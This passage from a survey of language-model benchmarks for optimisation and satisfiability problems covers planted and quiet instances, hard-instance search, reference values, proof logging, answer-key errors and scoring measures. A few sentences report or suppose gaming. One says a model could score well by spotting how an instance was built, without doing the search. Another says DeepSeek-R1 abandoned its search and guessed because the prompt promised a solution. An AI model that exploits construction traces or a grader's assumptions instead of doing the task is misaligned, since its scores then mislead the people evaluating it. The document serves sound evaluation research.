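| Average share of agreeing literals | 57.1% | 50% |

Balanced formulas were much harder for solvers than naively planted ones. Jia and colleagues ran survey propagation, an algorithm based on statistical physics, on formulas with 10,000 variables. It solved naively planted formulas up to density 5.6, but stopped working at about 4.25 on both ordinary random formulas and balanced ones, even though every balanced formula has a solution. WalkSAT's running time grew polynomially with size on naively planted formulas but exponentially on balanced ones.

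If q is smaller still, most literals are false under the hidden solution, and a majority vote is worse than guessing. With q = 0.4 and 200 variables, WalkSAT could no longer solve formulas much above density 5. Three sets of planted formulas with the same size and density can give very different scores, because counting literals helps on the first set, is useless on the second and is misleading on the third.

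### Quiet planting

Planting is *quiet* when the instances are hard to tell apart from random ones. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) explains that balanced formulas are called quiet because they suppress evidence of the planting. Balancing single literals may not be enough, since pairs of literals may still reveal information about the solution.

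One way to remove that trace from 3-SAT is to use only clauses in which an odd number of literals, one or three, agree with the hidden solution. Each literal and each pair of literals then looks random. But anyone who knows the rule can rewrite each clause as an equation about whether a sum of three variables is odd or even, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for systems of linear equations, solves these equations quickly. The method by Ahmadi and colleagues, which can hide several solutions with any chosen pattern of differences between them, has the same weakness. They suggest adding a little noise to block Gaussian elimination. They also prove that distinguishing their formulas from random ones is hard for algorithms that rely only on statistics of the clauses, a class that includes many common methods but not Gaussian elimination.

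In graph colouring, the natural method of planting is already quiet over a range of densities. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009), in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, give each point a random colour and then draw lines at random between points of different colours. On graphs with 100,000 points and five colours, a local search algorithm performed the same on planted and random graphs at densities where random graphs are still colourable. Adding more lines eventually makes the planted colouring easy to find, which for five colours happens when each point has more than 16 neighbours on average. With three colours there is no hard range, according to their analysis, which is a concern for benchmarks that plant three-colourings, a popular type of question. Their result does not carry over to random satisfiability, where the simplest planting method leaks information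 about the solution.

All these results describe typical instances with a very large number of variables. Mandrà and colleagues therefore consider quiet planting less valuable for small and medium-sized benchmarks. A formula short enough for a model to work through in text may well have a visible bias by chance, or several solutions besides the planted one.

### Planted problems with a difficulty setting

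Researchers who test quantum computers and other special-purpose hardware have built planted optimisation problems in which one or two settings control the difficulty. The basic problem comes from the physics of magnets. Each variable is +1 or −1, each pair of variables has a number that sets its energy when the two are equal or different, and the task is to find the values with the lowest total energy.

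*Wishart planted ensemble* (Hamze, Raymond and colleagues, 2020) builds each instance from random linear equations that a hidden solution satisfies. Suppose each variable must be 1 or −1 and the hidden solution is x = 1, y = −1, z = 1. The equations might be 2x + 5y + 3z = 0 and 4x + y − 3z = 0. The cost of an answer is the sum of the squares of the two left-hand sides, which is zero for the hidden solution and 10² + 2² = 104 for x = y = z = 1. Multiplying out the squares and dropping the constant 64 leaves 28xy − 12xz + 24yz. The solver receives only this expression and has to make it as small as possible, while the designer already knows that the minimum is −64.

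The ratio of equations to variables controls the difficulty. With few equations, many answers come close to zero cost, and a search soon finds an acceptable one. With many equations, the costs guide the search towards the hidden solution. At intermediate ratios, the problems become extremely hard. With 64 variables, parallel tempering, a strong search method from physics, failed to find even an approximate solution in about 11 hours. Mandrà and colleagues point out that the difficulty also depends on how many digits the numbers have, and that the number of solutions can be known only by checking every answer.

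The tile method builds a large problem from small ones. *Computational hardness of spin-glass problems with tile-planted solutions* (Perera, Hamze and colleagues, 2019) studies it in detail. The method places the variables where the lines of a square grid cross and colours the squares like a chessboard. Each dark square has its own small cost function, which is lowest when the variables at its four corners are equal. Making all the variables equal therefore minimises the cost of every dark square, and so the total cost. The generator then disguises this solution by flipping some of the variables and adjusting the costs to match.

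Each of the four types of square has between one and four best arrangements, not counting reversals. The mix of types controls the difficulty, which Perera and colleagues found to vary widely. They also acknowledge that special methods for planar graphs solve every instance on a square grid in polynomial time, so these instances are hard only for methods that ignore this structure. *Chook* (Perera, Akpabio and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that generates both Wishart and tile problems. Its three-dimensional tile problems can be many orders of magnitude harder than random problems.

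These methods are useful for benchmarks because they provide a known optimum at sizes where no exact solver could find one. The risk is that a model may score well by noticing how an instance was constructed. If it recognises a square grid or a disguised set of equations, it can solve the problem without doing the search that the test is meant to measure.

### Libraries and the search for slow instances

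Designers can also start from existing instances in libraries such as TSPLIB, but a whole instance rarely fits comfortably into a prompt. The TSPLIB instance gr229 has 229 cities, and a full list of its distances would have 26,106 entries. A benchmark can instead pick, say, 12 of the cities at random and give only the 66 distances between them. The sample keeps some features of the real map, such as clusters of nearby cities, and a model is unlikely to have seen it before. However, it is easier than the original, since a computer can solve any 12-city instance in a moment.

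A more direct approach is to search for instances that make a solver slow. Marshall, Martin-Mayor and Hen (2016), in *Practical engineering of hard spin-glass instances*, started with a random instance of the magnet problem, changed the sign of one randomly chosen number and timed a solver on the result. They kept the change if the solver took longer, and sometimes if it did not, so that the search would not get stuck. In one run, 20 accepted changes made the instance take about 25 times as long to solve. The instances were also hard for parallel tempering, which the search had not used.

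Fravel and colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure. For the travelling salesman problem, an instance is a list of the 190 distances between 20 cities. An off-the-shelf optimisation program proposes a list, Concorde solves it, and the program uses the solving time to choose its next list. After up to 100,000 rounds, the slowest instance from the main experiment took Concorde 8.0 seconds. The slowest found by random sampling took 0.8 seconds, and gr229, the slowest of the 58 TSPLIB instances, took 2.2 seconds.

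Concorde's random choices depend on a starting number, called a seed, so these times come from runs with seeds that the search had not used. This was necessary because another instance took 10.0 seconds with the search's seeds and only 1.3 with new ones.

The 8-second instance has distances that are all nearly equal. Fravel and colleagues ran a simple local search on it from 300 random starting tours, and 262 runs ended within 1% of the optimum. Good tours are therefore easy to find, and most of Concorde's work probably goes into proving that no other tour is shorter. A language model that only has to return a tour doesn't need that proof. If the benchmark gives credit for nearly optimal tours, this instance is easy, even though it is one of the slowest 20-city instances for the solver. But on another slow instance, which the instance search found when distances could run up to 10,000, only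 86 of the 300 runs came within 1%.

The results also depend on the solver. One scheduling instance took 18.2 seconds with the solver the search had targeted and 0.33 seconds with another. Fravel and colleagues therefore define difficulty only relative to a particular solver or group of solvers. They note that no single instance is hard in the strict sense, because a program could store its answer. A low score on instances from such a search shows that a model does badly on problems that are slow for one solver, which is useful only if there is some reason to expect the same problems to be hard for both.

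### Difficulty measured on the models themselves

A designer can avoid that mismatch by measuring difficulty with the language models under test instead of a solver. Yang and colleagues do this for the ten difficulty levels of each problem in their benchmark. After experts choose the settings by hand, they calibrate the scale on model results, so that models solve more than 90% of instances at level 1 and fewer than 10% at level 10. They argue that no single formula could set the levels for all 25 problems because their structures differ too much.

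Yang and colleagues describe the calibration as an after-the-fact check that does not affect how they generate problems, but it still limits what their results can show. One of their main findings is that the benchmark brings advanced models below 10%, which is close to how they defined level 10. The superstring problem is an exception, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored above 50% at the top level. Yang and colleagues left its difficulty unchanged because all the other models were already doing badly.

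The levels are also calibrated to the models of early 2025. If a newer model solves every instance at level 10, it has surpassed those models, but one needs the underlying sizes and densities to tell by how much.

Pati and colleagues' harder set contains only instances that at least one leading model failed. This keeps out questions that every model can answer, but selecting instances this way also lowers the scores. They also record how long a solver took on each instance, a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any language model.

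Suppose six models each have a 90% chance of solving any given instance, and their failures are independent. All six succeed on 53% of instances, and the filter removes these. On the remaining 47%, each of the six scores only 79%. A seventh model of the same ability, which took no part in the filtering, would still score 90%. Real failures are not independent, so the true effect may be smaller, but it works in the same direction. A model released after the benchmark can therefore appear better than the models used for filtering even if it is no more capable.

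## How can an answer be graded when the best answer is hard to verify?

Grading an answer to an optimisation problem can involve checking both its feasibility and its optimality. Feasibility is easy to check. A knapsack with a thousand items takes at most a thousand additions, and a tour only requires confirming that every city appears once.

Optimality is a claim about every other answer, including all the ones that nobody has looked at.

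### Why "nothing is better" has no short proof in general

The three-item knapsack from earlier has a capacity of 10. A weighs 6 and is worth 30, while B and C weigh 5 each and are worth 24 and 23. The statement "47 is the optimum" combines two claims, that some selection is worth at least 47 and that no selection is worth 48 or more. The selection of B and C proves the first claim. The second belongs to coNP. A false claim of this kind is quick to refute with a selection worth 48 or more, but a true one may have no short proof. If such true claims always had short proofs, even for a single NP-complete problem, then NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists doubt that they are, though nobody has proved that they differ.

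In the early 1980s, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined a class of questions called DP, each of which combines an NP condition with a coNP condition. They proved that "is the shortest tour exactly D long?" is DP-complete, meaning that every question in DP can be translated into it. If a short certificate could always prove the exact length of the shortest tour, NP would therefore equal coNP.

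These results apply to problems in general, but many individual instances have short proofs. A benchmark designer needs either instances with short proofs or a way to grade answers without a proof.

### Where a reference value comes from

The objective value of an answer is the quantity to maximise or minimise, such as the total value of a packing or the length of a tour. A *reference value* is the objective value that a benchmark grades answers against. Benchmark designers obtain reference values in five main ways.

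| Source of the reference | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver, run to the end | The value is optimal, if the solver and its input are correct | Running time can grow exponentially, so instances stay small |
| Target set in the question | A checker can fully confirm that an answer meets it | Answers better than the target earn nothing extra |
| Planted solution | An answer this good exists | The instance may contain traces of the solution |
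| Best known or heuristic value | An answer this good exists | The distance to the optimum is unknown |
| Bound from a relaxation | No answer is better than this | The bound may be far from any real answer |

Solving every instance exactly gives the strongest guarantee that the labels are correct, but it excludes instances that take the solver too long. Pati and colleagues allow their solver an hour per instance and drop any that it has not finished by then. Half of the instances in their harder set took 2.5 seconds or less, and the slowest 1% took about 11 minutes or more.

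Yang and colleagues set target lengths for their travelling salesman questions so that answers can be graded without knowing the shortest route. The questions range from 5 cities with a target of 100 to 40 cities with a target of 300.

The target determines what the question tests. In the three-item knapsack, only B and C together reach any target from 31 to 47, so all of these targets require the optimum. With a target of 30, the best-ratio rule passes by taking A. On a large instance, the designer may not know which case applies. A target is also useless if no answer meets it, so Yang and colleagues build every instance to have at least one solution.

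Planting, described earlier, is a common way to guarantee that a problem has a solution of known quality, but it does not usually guarantee that this solution is the best one. A graph with a planted four-colouring can certainly be coloured with four colours, but three might be enough. In some constructions, such as the Wishart problems, the planted solution is provably the best.

A heuristic's result, or the best value anyone has found, is easy to obtain but also easy to mistake for the optimum. Suppose the shortest tour has length 100, but nobody knows this, and a heuristic finds one of length 105. A model that returns a tour of length 107 then appears to be 1.9% above the optimum, when it is actually 7% above.

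### Bounds from a relaxation

A relaxation is an easier version of a problem, made by dropping one of its rules. Every answer to the original problem is still allowed, so the best answer to the relaxation is at least as good as the true optimum.

The usual relaxation of the knapsack problem allows the packer to cut items into pieces. The best plan is then to pack items in order of value per unit of weight, highest first. All of A goes in, and 4/5 of B fills the remaining 4 units, for a value of 30 + 0.8 × 24 = 49.2. No selection of whole items can be worth more than this, and since the items have whole-number values, none is worth more than 49. The *optimality gap* is the relative distance between an answer's objective value and the optimum or reference value. For B and C, worth 47, the gap is at most 2/49, or about 4%, and we can establish this without checking any other selection.

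The bound also has a short certificate. Multiplying each item's weight by 4.8, B's value per unit of weight, gives a baseline for that item. A's value is 1.2 above its baseline (30 against 28.8), B's equals its baseline, and C's is 1 below. The baselines of any selection that fits in the bag add up to at most 48, and the selection's value can exceed that total by at most A's 1.2, so it is worth at most 49.2. The same argument works for a thousand items, with one multiplier and a thousand multiplications.

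A tour uses two connections at every city, and each connection joins two cities. Adding up the lengths of the two shortest connections at every city and halving the total therefore gives a lower bound on the length of any tour.

Bounds come closer to the optimum for some problems than for others. In graph colouring, points that are all joined to one another must each have a different colour, so the size of any such group is a lower bound on the number of colours needed. But Jan Mycielski showed in 1955 that a graph in which no three points are all joined to one another can still need any number of colours. An answer that is far from its bound may therefore be poor, or it may be optimal and the bound poor.

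A bound is most useful together with a good known answer, because the optimum lies between the two. The best selection in the example is worth between 47 and 49, so a model that packs only A, worth 30, has reached between 61% and 64% of the optimum. That range is narrow enough for most comparisons between models.

### Solvers that stop early or make mistakes

Exact solvers often close the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases, as the earlier argument did with selections that include A and selections that don't. On a large instance, a solver may go through millions of cases while tracking the best answer so far and the best bound on the remaining cases. If it runs out of time, it returns its best answer with a status showing that the proof is unfinished.

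A benchmark script that saves the value but ignores the status would record that unfinished result as the optimum. If the solver had stopped after finding A alone, the answer key would be 30, and a grader that requires an exact match would mark B and C wrong.

Some published datasets mislabel the status of problems in a similar way. *ASTOR* (2026), a benchmark for translating word problems into a form that a solver can read, reran the solver code supplied with an existing collection of such problems. Its corrections include nine items recorded as "optimal" with no value attached. Eight of these have no feasible answer, and in the ninth the objective can improve without limit.

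A solver can report the status "optimal" without having found the exact optimum. By default, Gurobi does so once its best answer and its bound are within 0.01% of each other. If the optimum is around a million, an answer about 100 better could exist. Most solvers also use rounded decimal numbers and accept answers that violate a rule by a tiny amount. *RPX* (2026), a system for certifying that a rewritten optimisation model matches the original, warns that exact arithmetic can contradict a solver's status in such borderline cases.

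Solvers do return wrong results, though rarely. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) tested a method that calls a solver repeatedly while working on one optimisation problem. Gurobi wrongly reported a solution as optimal nine times, on four instances. A version of the solver SCIP that uses exact arithmetic gave four wrong results.

Any feasible answer that beats the reference value proves that the reference was not optimal, so benchmark designers can catch some wrong references without extra work. But a wrong reference can go unnoticed indefinitely if every model does badly on the instance and nobody finds a better answer.

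### Proofs that a program can check

Proof logging exposed the errors in those hitting-set runs. With proof logging, a solver writes a proof along with its answer, and a separate program, the proof checker, verifies the proof. The checker does no searching, so it can be much simpler than the solver.

The idea comes from satisfiability, where a solver often has to show that a formula has no solution. Take a formula with four clauses:

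- x or y
- x or not y
- not x or z
- not x or not z

Whatever the value of y, one of the top two clauses holds only if x is true. The bottom two likewise force x to be false, so no assignment satisfies the formula. The proof lists the derived facts, "x" and then "not x", and the checker confirms that each follows from earlier lines. For a large formula the list may have millions of lines, but the checker still processes them one at a time.

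The theory of coNP suggests that proofs of optimality can't always be short. Armin Haken proved this limit for the resolution proof system in 1985, when he showed that it needs exponentially long proofs that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole. Reasoning with inequalities gives short proofs of the same fact, but no known proof system has short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula.

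Inequalities also give a neat proof for the knapsack. Let a be 1 if A is in the bag and 0 if not, and define b and c likewise. A and B together weigh 11, and so do A and C, so neither pair fits:

$$a + b \le 1, \qquad a + c \le 1$$

Multiplying the left inequality by 24 and the right one by 23, then adding them, gives

$$47a + 24b + 23c \le 47$$

The bag's value, 30a + 24b + 23c, is never more than the left-hand side, so no selection is worth more than 47. *PBLean* (2026) works with VeriPB, a proof format that records steps of this general kind.

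Proof logging has been compulsory for several years in the main tracks of the annual competition for satisfiability solvers, according to *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025). It is less common for optimisation. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes certificates of optimality for plans as still at an early stage. One property it lists for a good certificate is that checking takes time polynomial in the combined size of the task and the certificate, a condition that even an enormous certificate can meet.

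Most of the extra time these proofs require goes into checking them. In the hitting-set experiments, writing the proof added 10.7% to the running time for the median instance, and 100% at the 90th percentile. Checking it took a median of nearly six times as long as solving with logging turned on. The checker still verified proofs for 712 of the 741 solved instances within a limit of ten hours each. A benchmark has to write and check a proof only once per instance, and its instances are usually small, so the extra time would rarely be a serious obstacle.

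A proof covers only the constraints that the solver received. Suppose a script enters B's weight as 4 instead of 5. A and B then fit together and are worth 54, and the solver can produce a valid proof that 54 is optimal. To guard against such errors, *PBLean* also proves, in the proof language Lean, that the constraints correctly express the original mathematical problem. A person still has to check that this mathematical problem matches the English prompt.

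### Several correct answers

Many instances have more than one optimal answer. If the knapsack had a fourth item D, also with weight 5 and value 23, then B and D would be as good as B and C. A single solution can also be written in several ways. A tour of ten cities can be written in 20 ways, since it can start at any city and run in either direction. A three-colouring can be written in six ways, since the names of the colours can be swapped.

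The grader should therefore test the submitted solution itself instead of comparing it with a stored one. For a knapsack problem, it should read the list of items, add up their weights and values, and compare the total value with the reference value. It should ignore any total the model gives, since the model may have added wrongly.

Some benchmarks compare each answer with a stored one. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, note that NATURAL PLAN, a test of planning trips and meetings, scores each plan against one reference, whereas the colouring checker in *NPHardEval* accepts any valid colouring. Their experiments suggest that comparing with one reference does more than add random noise to the scores. They gave six openly available models puzzles with several known solutions and asked each puzzle 32 times. Each model strongly favoured one solution. On one set of puzzles,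 any two models favoured the same solution in 63% to 91% of cases, against about 30% by chance.

The solution that models favoured was often the one a systematic search would reach first. In the models tested, reversing the order in which the prompt listed the possible values tended to change the favoured solution. If the stored answer was the favoured solution, models would score well, but their scores could fall if the designer listed the values in a different order, even though their ability to solve the puzzles had not changed.

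Pati and colleagues check the model's answer by adding it to the original constraints and running the solver again, a method that accepts any valid answer. To make this work, they had to switch off a component of their graph software that kept only one standard form of each graph and so rejected valid graphs written in other ways.

Checkers need testing too. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark in which models design algorithms for large optimisation problems, ran its feasibility checkers on all the solutions Gurobi produced. Any rejection meant that either the checker or the solver code was wrong. Some checkers had overly tight tolerances or misread the solution format, while some solver code left out constraints or had mistakes in the objective. This test can't reveal checkers that accept infeasible solutions, and human experts found a few checks that were empty or incomplete. Testing the checkers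 on solutions known to be infeasible would expose many of those.

### Instances with no solution

If every question has a solution, a model can rely on that fact. In one failed attempt on the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 noted that the problem statement promised a solution, then gave up its search and guessed. Including unsolvable instances stops models from relying on that promise, but the designer must know which instances are unsolvable. In 2025, researchers at Apple marked models wrong for failing to solve river-crossing puzzles that have no solution.

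A heuristic can't show that a problem is unsolvable, because it may fail to find a solution that exists. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this difficulty in a problem from quantum computing, fitting one network inside another. Each point of the smaller network may occupy a connected chain of points in the larger one, and a point with many neighbours needs a long chain. If the shortest possible chains add up to more points than the larger network has, no fit exists, and a program can establish this almost instantly. An instance that passes the quick tests may still be unsolvable, so the team ran an exact solver on it.

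Grading a model's claim that an instance has no solution is harder than labelling the instance, because the model has no solution to submit for checking. Pati and colleagues check only whether the verdict matches the label. A model that called every instance in their harder set unsolvable would score 30.7%, more than some of the real models did. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 leaned strongly towards calling instances unsolvable. On three-colouring, it got 99.8% of the unsolvable instances right but only 5.9% of the solvable ones.

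If a model claims that a network cannot be coloured with three colours, asking it for a proof would help where a short one exists. For example, four points that are all joined to one another need four colours, and a program can check those points as easily as it checks a colouring. But many networks that cannot be coloured with three colours contain no such group, and for those the model would have to write a much longer proof.

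### How often are reference answers wrong?

The best evidence comes from a related kind of test, in which a model reads a business problem in ordinary language and writes a program that passes it to a solver. The grader runs the program and compares the resulting objective value with a stored one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) audited three of these benchmarks in *OptiMind*. Academics and doctoral students in operations research, the field that studies such problems, reviewed every item four times over a month.

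| Problem found | IndustryOR | MAMO-Complex | OptMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any problem needing a correction | 50% | 51% | 41% |
| Wrong reference answer | 25% | 19.9% | 6% |
| Missing data | 0% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Ambiguous wording | 11% | 1.4% | 7% |
| Unclear whether fractions are allowed | 4% | 20.4% | 0% |
| No feasible answer | 2% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Half of the IndustryOR items needed some correction, but only a quarter had a wrong reference value, so the headline figures are not rates of wrong answers.

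One wrong value in OptMATH is easy to refute by hand. The task is to deliver medical supplies between cities at the lowest cost. City 2 has one spare unit and city 6 has two, while city 0 needs one and city 3 needs two. OptMATH gives the optimum as 6, but a cheaper plan exists. Sending two units from city 6 to city 3 costs 1 each, and sending one unit from city 2 to city 0 costs 2, for a total of 4.

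In other cases, the correct answer depends on how one reads the question. In one of the audited problems, a company has 40 hours a week to make products A and B. A earns £30 and takes 6 hours, while B earns £10 and takes 3 hours. The company must make at least three times as many of B as of A. A takes four times as much storage space as B, and each week there is room for at most four units of A. It is unclear whether B has to share that space, and whether the company can make a fraction of a product.

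| Reading of the question | Fractions allowed | Whole products only |
|---|---|---|
| A and B share the storage space | £146.67 | £140 |
| The storage limit applies only to A | £160 | £150 |

The stored answer was 146.667, and the audit changed it to 160. Zhang and colleagues present this as an example of confusion over fractions, but both values require fractional products. They differ because they rely on different readings of the storage rule. Even careful experts can correct an ambiguous question and still leave another reasonable answer marked wrong.

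An earlier audit, in *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), found similar problems. Eleven experts examined seven benchmarks, and at least three of them confirmed each error. They put the error rate at 54% or more for IndustryOR and between about 8% and 26% for the other six. The two teams nearly agree on IndustryOR, but on MAMO-Complex Xiao and colleagues found errors in about 24% of items and Zhang and colleagues in 51%. The question of fractions, which affects a fifth of the items in the later audit, could explain much of the difference.

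These errors have a large effect on scores. With the same model and method, accuracy rose from 40–60% on the original benchmarks to 70–90% on the corrected ones. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) cites the high error rates as a reason to treat published scores as optimistic upper bounds. The OptiMind result suggests the opposite, since a wrong answer key usually lowers a capable model's score and raises it only when the model makes the same mistake as the key.

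Grading by value alone can also reward wrong work. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) found four programs that misrepresented the problem and still produced the correct number. If the three-item knapsack problem also limited the bag to two items, a program that omitted this limit would still return 47.

Such problems also occur well beyond optimisation. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major problems in 25.7% of them, with mathematics lowest at 13.2%. The agent also makes mistakes, so these rates are approximate. On one coding benchmark, 58% of its findings matched repairs that the maintainers had made independently, and some of the others were also real problems.

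### How much of this applies to generated instances?

A program that generates knapsack questions gives the same numbers to the prompt and the solver, so data should rarely be missing. The model also returns a selection or a tour, which the grader can test directly, so a wrong method that happens to give the right number is less of a concern. The error rates from the audits therefore should not apply unchanged to these problems.

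Program-generated problems can still lose data when a language model rewrites them as prose or stories. OptMATH, which was built this way, has far fewer wrong reference answers than the other two benchmarks, but 29% of its items have missing data. One description gives the cost of assigning an aircraft to two routes and then continues "and so on". A fixed template that prints every number avoids this risk.

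A mistake in a fixed template, however, affects every instance made from it. The harder set by Pati and colleagues has 329 instances of 39 types, or about eight per type, so one badly worded type would spoil about 2.5% of the test. Such a mistake is easier to spot than scattered ones, since every model would do unusually badly on the same type, and correcting the template fixes all its instances.

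Some labels in that set are more reliable than others. For each of the 228 solvable instances, the benchmark can store a solution that anyone can check quickly. The other 101 labels depend on a solver's finding that no solution exists, and a bug in the solver or its input could make one of them wrong without anyone noticing. Storing a machine-checkable proof with each of these instances would remove the need to trust the solver, though someone would still have to check that the constraints match the question.

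## How do scoring rules change what the results say?

Once benchmark designers have a reference value for each instance and a program to check the replies, they must reduce hundreds or thousands of graded replies to a few numbers. They do this in different ways, and the choice can change which model ranks first.

### Scoring one small knapsack

The three-item knapsack from earlier shows how the main measures differ. The best-ratio rule packs A, worth 30, while the optimum is B and C, together worth 47.

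The *feasibility rate* is the share of instances on which the model gives a feasible answer. *Exact-optimum accuracy* is the share on which the answer is feasible and matches the reference value. Both measures give the same score to a tour that is 1% too long and one that is three times too long.

Two other measures take account of quality. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *NP-Engine*, report the feasibility rate under the name "success rate" and add an *average ratio*, which compares each answer with the result of a heuristic:

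$$r = \frac{\text{model's value}}{\text{heuristic's value}} \ \text{(maximising)}, \qquad r = \frac{\text{heuristic's value}}{\text{model's value}} \ \text{(minimising)}$$

An infeasible answer gets r = 0, and the average covers all instances.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World*, present NLCO, a benchmark of 43 kinds of optimisation problem. They use the optimality gap, and report the *mean log gap*:

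$$\text{mean of } \log(1 + \text{gap}), \qquad \text{gap} = \frac{\text{model's value} - \text{reference value}}{\text{reference value}}$$

This form is for minimisation; for maximisation, the numerator changes sign. The logarithm limits the influence of a few very poor answers. If three answers are optimal and a fourth has a gap of 900%, the plain mean is 225%, while the mean log gap is 0.58, equivalent to a gap of 78% on every answer. The mean log gap covers only feasible answers.

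| Reply | Feasible | Optimal | Ratio to the best-ratio rule | Ratio to the optimum | Log gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B (too heavy) | No | No | 0 | 0 | Left out |
| A | Yes | No | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| B, C | Yes | Yes | 1.57 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Overall | 67% | 33% | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Packing only item A scores 1 against the heuristic, which also packs only A, but 0.64 against the optimum. The best packing scores 1.57 against the heuristic. Li and colleagues say their ratio ranges from 0 to 1, which is true only if no model beats the heuristic.

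Li and colleagues give the wrong optimum in one of their examples. A bag has capacity 20, and the four items weigh 3, 4, 7 and 8 and are worth 4, 5, 10 and 11. Their stated optimum is the first, third and fourth items, with a value of 25. Swapping the first item for the second gives a weight of 19 and a value of 26, so a model that found this packing would score 26/25, or 1.04.

In a maximisation problem with no negative values, the worst possible gap is 100%, so the log gap can't exceed 0.69. Minimisation problems have no such limit. A schedule, for example, can take ten times as long as necessary. An average log gap over both kinds of problem therefore depends more on the minimisation problems.

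### First on one measure, fifth on another

Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-NP, on the same ten kinds of problem that make up their benchmark. Of all the models they tested, it ranked first by success rate, with 93.1% against 91.5% for OpenAI's o3, but fifth by average ratio, with 46.6% against 76.9% for o3. Infeasible answers count as zero in the average ratio, so dividing it by the success rate gives the average quality of the feasible answers alone, which is 0.50 for the small model and 0.84 for o3.

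The training reward probably explains much of this. The model lost 1.5 points for an infeasible answer and received a feasible answer's ratio to the heuristic as its reward. Replacing an infeasible answer with a poor feasible one therefore raised the reward by more than 1.5 points, while doubling a feasible answer's ratio from 0.5 to 1 raised it by only 0.5.

On some problems, feasible solutions are very easy to find. One of the ten tasks is to split a network into two equal halves while minimising the total weight of the connections cut. Any equal split is feasible, and both o3 and the much weaker Qwen2.5-32B had a success rate of 100%. Their average ratios were nearly the same, at 51.4% and 51.7%. An arbitrary split may get a ratio of roughly one half on these networks, in which case neither model showed much skill at the task.

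The scoring rule even affects which problems appear hard. In the largest of the three size tiers used by Jiang and colleagues, 91% of answers to the travelling salesman problem were feasible, averaged over all models, but only 5% were optimal. For the maximum clique problem, which asks for the largest group of points that are all joined to each other, 85% were feasible and 78% were optimal. Any ordering of the cities is a valid tour, so feasibility is a weak test of an answer to the travelling salesman problem. Clique sizes are small whole numbers, so a good answer is often exactly optimal, whereas tours can have many slightly different lengths.

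### Averages that leave out the failures

Suppose two models each attempt ten instances. The first gives eight optimal answers and two with a gap of 50%. The second gives the same eight optimal answers and infeasible answers to the other two. The average gap over feasible answers is 10% for the first model and zero for the second. The second model looks better because the average excludes its failures.

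The results from Jiang and colleagues' largest tier include a reversal that could come from this effect:

| Model | Feasible | Optimal | Mean log gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.5% | 57.2% | 0.172 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 92.9% | 54.1% | 0.124 |
| o4-mini | 92.5% | 53.1% | 0.210 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 83.7% | 53.4% | 0.144 |

GPT-5.1 beats DeepSeek-V3.2 on feasibility and exact optimality, but has a worse gap. A rough calculation suggests that leaving infeasible answers out of the gap is not the main reason. If the two models did equally well wherever both gave a feasible answer, and only GPT-5.1 gave one on another 2.6% of instances, those extra instances would have to account for the whole difference in the log gap. GPT-5.1's values on them would have to average more than six times the optimum, which seems unlikely.

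GPT-5.1 probably makes larger errors than DeepSeek-V3.2 when it misses the optimum. Among feasible answers that are not optimal, its typical gap is about 53%, against 34% for DeepSeek-V3.2, assuming the log gaps use natural logarithms. Over all three tiers, most of the difference comes from bottleneck problems, in which a plan's value is that of its worst part, such as the finishing time of the last job. GPT-5.1's mean log gap on these problems is 0.18, and DeepSeek-V3.2's is 0.11. On the other two types of objective, the models' mean log gaps are within 0.01 of each other.

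Leaving out failures could matter more in the comparison between o4-mini and Grok-4.1-Fast. They find the optimum about equally often, but o4-mini gives a feasible answer on 8.8% more of the instances. By the same calculation, o4-mini's worse gap could be explained if its answers on those extra instances averaged 2.3 times the optimum.

Jiang and colleagues also plot *performance profiles*, which avoid the problem. For each instance, they divide a model's value by the best value that any tested model found, and treat an infeasible answer as infinitely bad. The profile shows the share of instances on which the model is within a factor of 1.2, 1.5 and so on of the best. As the factor grows, the curve levels off at the model's feasibility rate, so failures lower the curve instead of being left out. However, the profile compares each model with the best tested model rather than the optimum, so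 the least bad model counts as best even on an instance where every model does badly.

### Giving harder levels more weight

*NPHardEval* has ten difficulty levels for each task and combines them into a *weighted accuracy*:

$$WA = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i A_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i}, \qquad w_i = i$$

Here A_i is the accuracy at level i, and the weights add up to 55. A model that solves every instance up to level 5 and none above it has a plain accuracy of 50% but a weighted accuracy of 15/55, or 27%. A model that solves half the instances at every level scores 50% either way. The designers concede that linear weights are simplistic. There is no evidence that level 10 deserves ten times the weight of level 1, and other weights could change the ranking of two models whose accuracy falls differently as difficulty rises.

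### What a fixed answer earns

Random guessing gets half of yes/no questions right on average, and always giving the same answer does better if that answer is the more common one. *NPHardEval* poses the decision versions of the travelling salesman and graph colouring problems as true-or-false questions, and acknowledges that it can't rule out lucky guesses.

In the harder set by Pati and colleagues, 228 of the 329 instances have a solution. Under *verdict-only grading*, which checks only the claim that a solution does or doesn't exist, a program that always replied "solvable" would score 69.3%. Eight of the twelve models that Pati and colleagues tested without tools scored less than that.

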